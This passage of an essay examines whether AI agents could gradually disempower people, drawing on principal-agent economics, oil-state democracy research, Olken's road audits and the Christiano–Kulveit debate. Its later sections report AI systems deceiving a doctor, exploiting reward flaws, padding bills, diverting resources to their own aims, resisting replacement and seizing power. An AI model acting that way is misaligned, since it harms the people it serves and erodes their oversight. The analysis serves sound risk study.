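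Principals in these models also usually know every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson mention an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, said that anyone could easily write down a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards such an action. The disaster follows so directly from the assumption that economists have had little reason to study it. One reader replied that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that a literature meant to describe real delegation should cover such cases. Models of this kind might well be able to cover them, but someone would still have to build those models.

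Some evidence from AI systems suggests that ability matters. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in 2022 that more capable agents often exploited flaws in their rewards, scoring higher than less capable agents on the proxy reward but lower on what the designers wanted. In the small model, this would be like a manager who had learned to collect the bonus for a failed project.

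In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a principal who doesn't know which kind of AI she has. In one example, a doctor knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating someone who needs it counts as +1 and treating someone who doesn't counts as −1, so without more information she treats nobody and scores 0. She then gives an AI some fact about each patient that happens to separate the 40% who need treatment from the 60% who don't.

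An honest system tells her which group needs treatment, and she scores 0.4 per patient. A hostile system tells her that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie fits the overall rate she already knows. She treats the larger group instead of the smaller one and scores −0.6 per patient.

More information therefore makes a good AI system more useful and a bad one more dangerous. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the system can affect. If the doctor knows that only 25% of patients need treatment, and the system's information only picks out 1% of them from the rest, a hostile system can get at most that 1% wrongly treated. It is extreme to assume that a system wants to do as much harm as possible, and most agents in economics only want more money or less work. But the example supports the commenter's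 distinction between average results and the worst ones.

### How an ordinary rent could add up

Christiano's own answer to Hanson, which he gave to Carlier and Davidson, is that rents are a problem because they make AI systems collectively richer. People used to be the only superpower, and they would now have a competitor with which they might one day come into conflict. He compares this to the rise of China as a rival to the United States. His argument doesn't require the rents to be large. Models of delegation can estimate a rent, but not what the agent later does with it.

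Adding saving to the small model shows how this could work. Suppose the owner starts with savings of 1,000 and the agent with none, and savings earn 5% a year. Averaged over many such projects, the owner receives 81 a year and the agent receives a rent of 6. The owner saves 20% of her income, including interest, while the agent saves everything.

| Year | Owner's yearly spending | Owner's savings | Agent's savings | Agent's share of savings |
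|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 134 | 1,740 | 286 | 14% |
| 50 | 172 | 2,689 | 1,256 | 32% |
| 75 | 221 | 3,906 | 4,540 | 54% |
| 100 | 283 | 5,467 | 15,660 | 74% |

The owner is never worse off than the year before, and by the end she spends 2.7 times as much as at the start. The agent still overtakes her in year 71. If the rent is 10.5 and the owner gets 76.5 a year, the agent overtakes her in year 55.

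Most of this comes from the savings rule. If the agent also saved only 20% of its income, it would own less than 4% of the total after a century and could never own more than about 4.4%, even with the same rent of 6 a year. So Hanson could be right that rents stay modest and Christiano could still be right to worry, if AI systems save far more of their income than people do. A human manager spends most of his pay on his family and eventually retires, while an AI system might have no such expenses. But it could build up savings only if someone let it keep the money.

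### Who would keep the rent

AI systems don't currently own anything legally, and Hanson and Christiano both expect most of the wealth that AI creates to go to the owners of the AI systems. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that pads its answers to charge clients more. The client loses, as in any agency problem, but the extra money goes to whoever runs the agent.

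Legal ownership may not be essential. Carlier and Davidson suggest that an AI system could take its rent as computing time and use it for its own ends. A system that its users switch off after every task would have trouble carrying anything over to the next one. But a company's software might direct a growing budget towards the same purpose year after year, even as the company replaced its models, so that resources accumulated for that purpose without any single system accumulating them.

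When income goes to someone else, it may hardly matter to people at home whether the recipient is an AI or a foreign owner. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats income that autonomous AI keeps for itself just like income that goes to foreign owners. In both cases, people at home can't spend it. This is an accounting point and doesn't show whether AI systems would ever try to keep anything.

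*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, such as leisure, luxuries or a bigger department, so incentive pay can't improve its behaviour. Losses still occur because people can't write down everything they want. The paper's example is an agent that is supposed to resolve customers' requests quickly but closes them unresolved. If this is right, much of the loss is waste. The customer is worse off, but the agent gains nothing it could save, so the competitor Christiano describes would not get rich.

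Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the opposite view in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They argue that AI agents already have private information, because the system that assigns the work doesn't see everything the other agents have read or how they reached their answers. They also cite experiments in which models facing replacement acted against the people they were working for. Their remedy comes from economics. In their illustration, a mine owner who can't watch her worker offers him $100 for finding gold, which raises her expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

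Selection might also produce an interest without any system wanting anything. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that spread or die out depending on how well they reproduce, for example by being chosen for wider use. Helping people uses up resources a system could have used to spread. Being helpful can still help it spread if many copies fail together and people repair the helpful ones first. This advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems have helped them, or once the systems can repair themselves well enough. In this model, people's position weakens as the systems become more independent, which may come with greater ability but isn't the same thing. Lo and Zhao offer no data on how close real systems are to either threshold.

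### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models behave like the agents in these theories. In a comment on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Phelps and Ranson reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their user's aims in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted more to changes in what each party knew, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training.

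In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game around hidden effort. A model could either answer an easy question for its own reward, or give up that reward and pay a fee to uncover a danger in another agent's task. In one version, fixed scripts played the other agents, and uncovering the danger guaranteed that the team succeeded. Malenfant varied the fee and the model's share of the team's reward over 3,015 decisions per model, so he knew exactly when helping would leave the model better off.

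OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved like the manager in the small model. It never helped when helping would leave it slightly worse off, and always did when helping would leave it slightly better off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of all the cases where helping would leave it worse off. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of them, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. So a system can understand what would benefit it and still not pursue it, which counts against the idea that more capable systems must be greedier.

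Fable 5 looked much less generous when models played every part and had to pass on the warnings themselves. It uncovered the danger in 56% of cases when this was free but in only 6% when the fee was 0.15, even though everyone would still have done better at that fee if all had helped. Its team never succeeded, whatever the fee. The rewards were points that the models couldn't keep or spend, so the experiment measures how models respond to assigned payoffs. A model with goals of its own might behave differently.

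### Competition between AI systems

In the small model, an owner can't avoid paying rent by having AI systems undercut each other for the same job. A rival that offered to work for a bonus of 8 would idle, because effort would gain it only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and cost it 3. Rivals could compete the rent away by paying for the job in advance, since the job is worth 6 to whoever gets it, but an AI system without money can't do that. The owner could instead look for an agent that finds the work easier. If effort costs that agent only 1, the rent falls to 2.

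Carlier and Davidson think competition may be fiercer among AI systems than among people because software is cheap to copy. But copies of one model may also coordinate easily, which Hanson himself lists among the things that make delegation harder. Better inspection can also shrink the rent. In an experiment in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the agent's rent generally fell towards zero as tests of its work became more informative, but the tests cost money.

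Competition can also help when every system is biased. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which wants good treatment but also favours the drugs of the company behind it. If every relevant company has a system, the biases cancel out, because the companies are competing for the same sales. Collina and colleagues prove that the doctor then does about as well as she would with one perfectly aligned system, under certain conditions, mainly that some weighted mixture of the systems' goals comes close to her own.

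They tested this condition by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then giving it 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best mixture of the 100 resulting sets of judgements was much closer to the original set than any single one was. Random errors like these tend to cancel, but if all the systems preferred a little more computing power for themselves, no mixture of their goals would remove that shared bias. Christiano's scenario depends on shared biases.

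Market prices might restrain AI agents even when they all share the same bias. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents that pursue both profit and a score of no use to the owner, such as a test result obtained without doing the work. When agents everywhere divert capacity to the score, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

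However, diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits all firms. The disaster would cut profits but not scores, so the more likely it is, the less worthwhile honest work looks to the agents. With one set of illustrative numbers, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity. The chance of disaster is around 14% in the first case and nearly 99% in the second. If installed capacity grows slightly while the chance of disaster stays fixed, Pinter's formula implies that about 90% of the added capacity goes to useful work in the first case and about 14% in the second.

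This is a problem for Hanson's assumption that losses grow in step with activity, because two economies with identical technology can lose very different amounts. But Pinter chose the example's numbers, including a disaster that destroys 99% of output, to show that both outcomes are possible. When he asked frontier AI models for plausible values, their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion, though their adverse scenarios could mean much greater losses. Those estimates are guesses by the kind of system whose honesty is in question, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

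## What keeps shareholders and officials in check, and whether it would work on AI

Besides facing competition, the people who run companies and governments depend on other people's work, answer to courts and voters, and eventually die. These constraints limit the harm they can do. Christiano compared the purposes of AI systems with those of shareholders and corrupt officials, but an AI system with aims no worse than a corrupt minister's could do far more damage if it escaped the limits that apply to him.

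### Five limits

The limits might fail if AI systems pursue their own goals, or if a few people rule through AI systems that obey them.

| What limits shareholders and officials | AI systems with their own ends | People who rule through obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| They need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers | Weakens as AI takes over the work | Weakens in the same way |
| Subordinates can refuse orders or report crimes | Holds only if developers train some systems to refuse and report | Weakens, because rulers would choose systems that obey |
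| Others can sue them, prosecute them or vote them out | Courts can fine a company or ban a system, but can't threaten the system with prison | Holds while someone can still enforce the result |
| They die | Fails, because software can run indefinitely | Holds, though heirs may inherit the systems |
| They spend their gains on human wants | May fail | Holds |

Human rulers face two limits that AI systems might not. A corrupt minister still pays builders and gardeners, and he needs clean air and safe food as much as anyone else. He also can't rule forever, and his successors may change course. Soon after Stalin died in 1953, his successors began to release people from his labour camps. Companies replace their AI models far more often than countries replace their rulers, but this limits the harm only if somebody gives the new model a different purpose.

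The limits also support one another. A president who loses an election usually leaves, partly because police and soldiers would stop obeying him if he stayed. A company pays its fines because bailiffs would otherwise seize its property. If machines replaced the soldiers and the bailiffs, enforcing election results and court rulings would depend on whom the machines obeyed.

### What governments need people for

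Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people largely because they can't function without them. Governments competing with rivals needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. They think this need also helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, two generations after their autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law. Kulveit and colleagues examine how AI could weaken governments' reasons to serve people through taxes, the security forces and the law.

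A government that depends on taxes from skilled work loses money when its citizens are ill or badly taught. It also relies on most people to pay without being forced, since it can't inspect everyone. If AI companies paid most of the tax, the government would need healthy, willing taxpayers less.

Human security forces protect people from their government in two ways. A government can't badly mistreat the part of the population from which it recruits, because its soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, such as to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives. A government with automated forces would have less reason to fear a revolt or a refusal. It could also use AI surveillance to find the organisers of a protest and stop it before it began.

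Law depends on people too. A housing officer can overlook a late form, and a judge can read a harsh rule narrowly. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. The law could become so complicated that citizens would need an AI system to tell them their rights, and officials might need another to check the first one's decisions.

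Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But they point out that even these societies needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. This is a weak limit, since a government can do terrible things long before it collapses, but an automated state might not have it at all.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that an automated state might also have less petty corruption and better services. AI systems that stay under control don't take bribes, build their own power bases or defy their superiors out of conviction. Less corruption would be a real improvement for someone who now has to bribe a clerk to get a passport.

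But the obedience that stops a clerk from asking for a bribe could also stop him from protecting someone. Under a cruel government, petty corruption sometimes saves lives, as when a border guard takes money to let a refugee through. An honest machine in the guard's place would carry out orders better than he does, whether the government is good or bad.

### Governments that live on oil

If governments look after their citizens because they need them, governments that need their citizens less should treat them worse. No government has yet replaced its citizens with AI, but rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, provide a partial test. They can pay for schools, patronage and police without taxing their citizens much.

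*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) estimates that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimate is based on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and allows for differences in income, religion, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and how democratic each country had been five years earlier.

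The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. His model predicted a fall of 0.93 points after five years if the average income was $800 a year before the discovery, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Two of his other results fit the idea that governments serve the people they need. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Exports of food and other farm products didn't have the harmful effect that oil and mineral exports had. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and most of the money goes to private producers rather than the government.

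But 17% leaves most of the effect of oil unexplained. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand a say in how the government spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

A more serious problem is that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that a statistical model misses. For example, a country with weak courts might attract little investment except in oil, and might have struggled to become democratic even without oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that when he tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

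Haber and Menaldo (2011) raised this objection to the whole field in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and assembled much longer historical records to address it. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) then reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800, and argued that both sides were partly right. It found no strong evidence of harm before the 1970s, but a large harmful effect from about 1980. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. During the 1970s, the producing countries' governments took over the companies' local operations or forced them to accept new terms, and the money began to reach those countries' rulers.

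From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without substantial oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil countries. Haber and Menaldo had treated 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries as unharmed or even helped by their resources, because most had become more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross criticised this because countries without oil had made much more progress towards democracy.

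Later research hasn't settled the dispute. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was more than trivial but varied considerably between regions and institutions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and civil liberties. In Latin America the link may even be positive. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

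Overall, the evidence suggests that oil money often helps dictators stay in power when it goes to the government, but this is far from inevitable. The change in the 1970s may be the most useful evidence for AI, because the amount of oil wealth seems to have mattered less than who collected it. An AI boom whose profits went mainly to private companies might affect a government quite differently from one whose profits went to the state, although it would leave the companies with more money for lobbying.

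### What Norway shows

In 1995, Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13.5% of its GDP, between Syria's 15% and Iran's 12% on the latest figures Ross had. Yet Ross notes that large oil discoveries seem to have had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) argue in *The Political Resource Curse* that rulers accept parliaments and courts partly to win the cooperation of people who could otherwise hide their wealth or move it abroad. A ruler who already has oil money doesn't need that cooperation. But Norway's citizens had won a parliament and courts before the oil arrived, and could use them to watch how the government spent the money.

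Wiens and colleagues tested this with data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence on resources made a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy, and the effect built up over time. Resource dependence made no appreciable difference to whether a democracy survived. Democracies turned into dictatorships only 72 times in the data, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result is good news for countries that are already democratic. It also fits the view that resource wealth stabilises whatever kind of government is already in place, which *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, by Brooks and Kurtz, attributes to several other researchers.

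Norway is a less reassuring example for a fully automated economy. Even at its 1995 level, oil was a fairly small part of what the country produced. Norwegians still did most of the work, paid taxes and served in the army, so the government needed them almost as much as before. Even oil-rich dictators still need human soldiers, police and engineers. AI could remove the need for all of these people at once, which oil has never done. Norway shows that established institutions can survive when the government needs its people somewhat less, but no country has yet had a government that didn't need them at all.

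The bargain that Wiens and colleagues describe might also survive, but between different parties. If a government's revenue came mainly from a few AI companies that could move their data centres abroad, it would have to bargain with the companies' owners instead of its citizens.

Rentier states don't show that people would become poor, either. Irwin and colleagues, who use these states to argue for a tax on AI, write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is misleading about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ross describes the Arab oil states as a puzzle for political science because they have high incomes but haven't become democratic. According to research he cites, the Saudi government spent oil money on programmes that reduced the pressure for democracy. Living comfortably with little say in how one's country is run is close to what Kulveit and colleagues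 call relative disempowerment.

### How much corrupt officials take

Christiano's comparison also depends on how much corrupt officials take and how well checks restrain them. Both are hard to measure because officials hide what they steal. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured both by digging up roads to estimate how much had been stolen during their construction.

He studied 608 villages in Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme financed by the World Bank paid for the work, and a typical grant of about $8,800 was more than a village government normally spent in a year. Elected village teams bought the materials and hired the workers, and could steal by billing for gravel that never arrived or for work that neighbours had done for free.

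Olken told a random selection of the villages, after they had received the grant but before they started building, that government auditors would inspect the project. This raised their chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting. In some villages he also sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some of these he included anonymous comment forms.

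When the roads were finished, engineers took core samples to estimate how much material each contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road had actually cost, then compared that with what officials had reported. He also had several test roads built honestly, to measure how much material is normally lost during construction.

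| Villages | Reported road spending that was missing |
|---|---|
| No promised audit | 27.7% |
| Promised audit | 19.2% |
| Promised audit, with the village head facing election within two years | About 6% |

The audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or nearly a third, although one analysis puts the reduction at under 5 points. The reduction was just as large in villages that the auditors visited only after the road was finished, so the threat of an audit seems to explain most of it. Invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but neither the invitations nor the comment forms produced a statistically significant fall in missing spending overall. Villagers did stop some theft from wages, which they had a personal reason to watch, but not theft of materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost.

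Audits didn't end corruption even when they were certain to happen. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly missing receipts and improper tenders, which couldn't prove theft in court. Officials also gave more of the jobs to their own relatives, which the auditors didn't check, as often happens when people are judged by a proxy.

The experiment partly supports the idea that AI could do better. Nearly a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was coming, and an AI system that checked every delivery of gravel might catch most of that. AI would also have no relatives to favor when hiring.

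But the officials held back because they feared exposure in front of their neighbours and, most of all, losing an election. An AI system might feel no shame and have no office to lose. Its owner could still retrain or replace it after a bad audit, if someone independent could find out what it had done. Olken's engineers could dig into the road and measure it. An audit of an AI system would be much less useful if the only evidence came from that system or from others with the same faults.

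### A lobbying campaign with and without people

Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example of companies attacking the public interest. For decades the industry used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. It had human managers, scientists and salespeople throughout, so employing people doesn't guarantee that the truth comes out quickly.

Suppose a company sells a popular sweetener, and its own tests suggest that long-term use damages the kidneys. The managers keep the results secret, pay for research that casts doubt on the danger, run reassuring advertisements and lobby the legislature against a ban.

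With human staff, the plan needs the cooperation of many people. Suppose that 200 employees learn about the tests, and each has a 1% chance of reporting them in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If each person has only a 0.1% chance per year of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one does falls to 18% in one year but still reaches 86% over ten. Secrets are hard to keep among many people even when nearly all of them stay silent, though a long campaign like the tobacco industry's suggests that each person's chance of talking can be very small.

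Other people also get in the company's way. Some scientists turn down its money. A legislator whose brother needs dialysis has a personal reason to act. Customers sue, and a court forces the managers to hand over their emails and testify under oath. The government has a financial reason to step in, because sick workers pay less tax and need more treatment.

Now suppose that AI systems run the laboratory, write the studies and advertisements, and do the lobbying, while the human managers stay. If the company uses 200 copies of one model and they all react to the tests the same way, they provide no more protection than a single employee. If there is a 1% chance that the model reports the results, there is a 99% chance that none of the copies do. The company can also send each legislator a different argument, and send thousands of plausible letters to a public consultation without persuading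 anyone to write them.

AI could also help keep the company in check. A regulator with its own AI systems could check the company's studies, spot the false letters and notice kidney disease among customers years earlier. A developer could train its models to report serious dangers, and if a model did so nine times out of ten, it would be much more reliable than any human employee. A court might also get a complete record of the managers' instructions. But unless the law stopped it, the company would have a reason to buy a model that didn't report dangers and to keep as few records as possible.

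If AI systems replace the managers as well, fear of prison no longer restrains the company's decisions, because no human makes them. Human shareholders still have reasons to care whether the sweetener is harmful, since they lose money when a court fines the company and they or their children may use the product. If the company has no human owners either, a fine is only another cost to weigh against sales. And if the government no longer depends on workers for revenue, it has one less reason to ban a product that makes them sick.

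### Limits that people would have to build

Christiano's comparison is fair in one important way, since shareholders and officials already do a great deal of harm despite all these limits. But it leaves out how much more harm they might do without the limits, most of which don't come from the good character of the people they restrain. So whether AI purposes are as good as a shareholder's matters less than it seems to in judging how much harm AI might do.

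Governments could deliberately rebuild some of the limits. A law could require the AI systems in armies, police forces and large companies to refuse plainly illegal orders and report them to a court. It could also require an agency to keep people in the posts where refusal matters most, and to use models from several developers so that they would be less likely to fail in the same way. Permission for an AI system to run a public service could expire every few years unless a legislature renewed it, which would partly replace the limit that death and retirement now place on how long people hold power. Olken's results suggest that inspectors should be able to check physical evidence for themselves and publish what they find before an election.

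Refusal is the hardest of these to get right. Someone has to decide which orders are illegal, and a system that can refuse a tyrant might also refuse a legitimate government trying to correct it. Buyers would often prefer obedient systems. Kulveit and colleagues list greater control among the reasons governments will want AI, since it doesn't challenge authority as human officials sometimes do.

A government's need for its people is even harder to replace. A constitution could pay revenue from AI directly to citizens and give the government only what they agreed to pay back in taxes, which would partly restore its dependence on them. But this would work only if the government obeyed the constitution. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to protect people from another can just move the problem. If people relied on the state for their income because the economy no longer needed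 them, the state would gain power over them while having less reason to listen to them.

Any limit that people write into law or software can also be removed. A ruler can repeal a rule that AI soldiers must refuse illegal orders, or have a developer retrain them, whereas medieval kings had no way to remove the limit that came from needing human soldiers. Legal and software limits would therefore depend on people who had the power to defend them, and people are more likely to have that power while governments and companies still need their work. The Norwegian example suggests that institutions from such a period can survive a large change in where the money comes from, though Norwegians never had to defend theirs against a government that could do without them.

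## Whether the loss could be noticed and reversed in time

Disagreement about whether things are going well does little harm as long as people can still fix whatever went wrong once they agree. Christiano and Kulveit both fear that people will understand the problem too late to fix it. Their critics think a slow process leaves plenty of time.

### Why clarity might come late

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano doubts there will be a single point when people agree that things have gone wrong. Each handover may look reasonable. A council might let software sort planning applications, then let it decide the simple ones, then stop replacing planners who retire. No step would make the news, but after ten years nobody at the council could do the job without the software.

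A frightening accident might alert people to the danger. But Christiano points out that if companies and regulators get good at stopping small failures, people may see no medium-sized ones before one that is too big to recover from.

He expects people to protest, but against the wrong systems. Everyone can see a delivery robot, and a politician can win votes by banning it. The systems that choose a supermarket's suppliers or draft a ministry's budget may matter more, but hardly anyone sees them. Public anger could fade without changing who makes the decisions.

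A country that understands the problem may still be reluctant to act alone. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One hands most decisions to AI and grows by 10% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 3%. After ten years the cautious country's economy is about half the size of its rival's, and after twenty it is about a quarter. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries whose people have the least power could end up with the most powerful economies. How much this matters depends on how much keeping people in charge slows growth. If it slowed growth by only half a percentage point a year, the cautious country's economy would still be 91% as large as its rival's after twenty years.

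People may also need the automated systems in order to repair them. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but they have to go through other automated systems, which may not carry out their orders either. He told Filan in an interview that people would eventually be unable to undo such changes, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the systems would be powerful enough to stop them. A council that only lacked planners could train new ones in a few years, but a government whose armed forces no longer obeyed it might have no remedy.

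The faster the change, the earlier people would have to act. In the example economy, total spending grows by 15% a year and people's share of it falls from 90% to 15% in twenty years. Suppose reliable figures take two years to appear, and a remedy takes another five years to agree on and enforce. A remedy prompted by the figures for the very start would take effect in year 7, when people's share had fallen to about 48%. If total spending grew by 6% a year, their share in year 7 would still be 84%, and they could wait about 55 years before starting work on a remedy and still keep a majority.

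### How one loss leads to another

Most people expect the main parts of society to correct one another. Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread the damage. An invented haulage company shows how this might go:

1. The company replaces most of its drivers and clerks with AI, and its profits rise.
2. It spends some of the profit on lobbying against limits on automation, and some on advertisements that make the limits look old-fashioned.
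3. Legislators relax the limits, so the company and its rivals replace more workers.
4. The workers have less money to give to parties and campaigns, and their union can no longer threaten a strike, so there is less opposition the next time.
5. The government now gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, which gives it another reason to do what the companies want.

The company wants profit and the legislators want growth, but neither sets out to disempower anyone. Kulveit and colleagues already see early signs of these incentives: companies that build AI resist some kinds of regulation, states compete in AI research, and some people with AI partners try to make such relationships more respectable.

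A state income funded by taxes on AI is the obvious remedy for lost wages, but it is also Kulveit and colleagues' main example of a fix that moves the problem elsewhere. Suppose a household earns £30,000 a year and pays £6,000 of it in tax. If the family emigrates, the government loses £6,000 a year. After automation, the family earns nothing, but the government pays it £40,000 a year. The family is much better off financially but now depends on the government, which would save £40,000 a year if the family emigrated. The government could also delay payments to a district that voted against it, and people there would have no wages to live on and no taxes to withhold.

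The same thing can happen with other repairs. A government that protects people from harmful AI-made media gains the power to decide what they may see. Giving voters more direct control over the government would reduce that danger but leave the government more exposed to whatever preferences voters had picked up from that media.

In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a post from February 2025, Jan Kulveit complains that when he raises a worry about one part of society, people answer by pointing to another. When he says that automation will weaken people economically, they reply that the state will redistribute. When he says that the state will have less reason to care about people, they reply that culture and democracy will prevent the worst. When he raises doubts about culture, they suggest an economic or political solution. Each answer makes sense if only one part of society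 is in trouble. If the economy, the state and culture each had a 10% chance of failing people, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together only one time in a thousand, but if a single cause drove all three, they might fail together as often as one time in ten.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an August 2025 essay that criticises the paper, suggests a way to make people less dependent on yearly payments. The state would give everyone a lump sum funded by taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. At a 5% return, £800,000 would provide the family's £40,000 a year without further government decisions. A government that wanted to punish a district would have to seize people's property, which would be harder to pass off as an administrative delay. People would still rely on the state to enforce their ownership and not change the rule,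 but the author points out that owners already rely on the state for that today.

The essay also asks why the economy, the state and culture shouldn't reinforce one another in serving people, given that they serve people fairly well now. Voters with money and a free press can get rid of a bad law, and good laws protect the voters and the press. This is a serious gap in the argument for mutual reinforcement, which explains how a decline would spread but doesn't show that the initial pressure would be strong enough to start one. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI puts pressure on all three at once. Whether that pressure is stronger than the existing checks is an empirical question, and they offer no estimate.

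### The case for responding as problems appear

The essay's main practical conclusion is that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. The essay contrasts this slow loss of influence with two faster dangers, an AI system that seizes power and a small group that uses AI to stage a coup. People have to prepare for those in advance, because by the time either becomes obvious, it may be too late to stop. People could study a slow loss of influence as it happened and respond much better than they could now, with far more capable AI to help them. If things ever got so bad that nobody could secure the basics of life, everybody would have a very strong reason to fix it.

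He also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long, as the slow scenario seems to require. During the years the decline would take, developers could have millions of systems working on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Systems aligned well enough to help would make their successors better aligned, and if they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI that seeks power.

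He accepts that most people might lose their influence to a small elite, but he finds it hard to see how the elite would lose theirs too if AI did what its owners wanted. Honest AI advisers could warn the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. These people also deal with one another repeatedly, so each would have a reason to keep a bargain. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI. His notes are rough and based on a couple of days' reading.

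The argument that everyone would have reason to act is weakest on whether they could still act by then. People who can't afford food have every reason to resist but little means of doing so, while people who are growing richer have more power to change things but less reason to. Responding late works only if there is a period in between when the harm is obvious and people can still do something about it.

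The author acknowledges much of this and tries to write the best case against his own view. In his story, nobody expects to die, so people's selfish reasons to object are weak. People prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. More and more people come to think that AI deserves to inherit the world. Governments can't strike a deal because each would need its own AI to inspect the other's training data and code, and neither will admit the other's AI without inspecting it first.

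He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Companies need AI that tells the truth about things people can check, and he thinks that honesty might well carry over to things they can't. He also thinks culture often changes because older people die, and fewer would die if AI extended their lives. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they have retired and lost touch, and that the same could happen to nearly everyone.

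### Whose AI would help

Kulveit replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if AI systems do what their developers want and settle conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He is concerned with whom the systems serve. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, ministers end up approving decisions that they no longer shape. If it serves the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship, which he expects officials and citizens to fight.

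Two questions are why ministers wouldn't see the loss of control coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Neither has an easy answer, but official aims can be met in many ways. For example, a ministry could protect people thoroughly without consulting them.

They also disagreed about culture. The essay argues that people who still have most of the money will get the culture they want, because producers cater to paying customers. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what the customers want. He said, for example, that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with hardly any money influence the thinking of Elon Musk, the richest man in the world. The author answered that the AI systems producing culture would have human owners. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf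 pointed out that human owners already produce clickbait when it pays.

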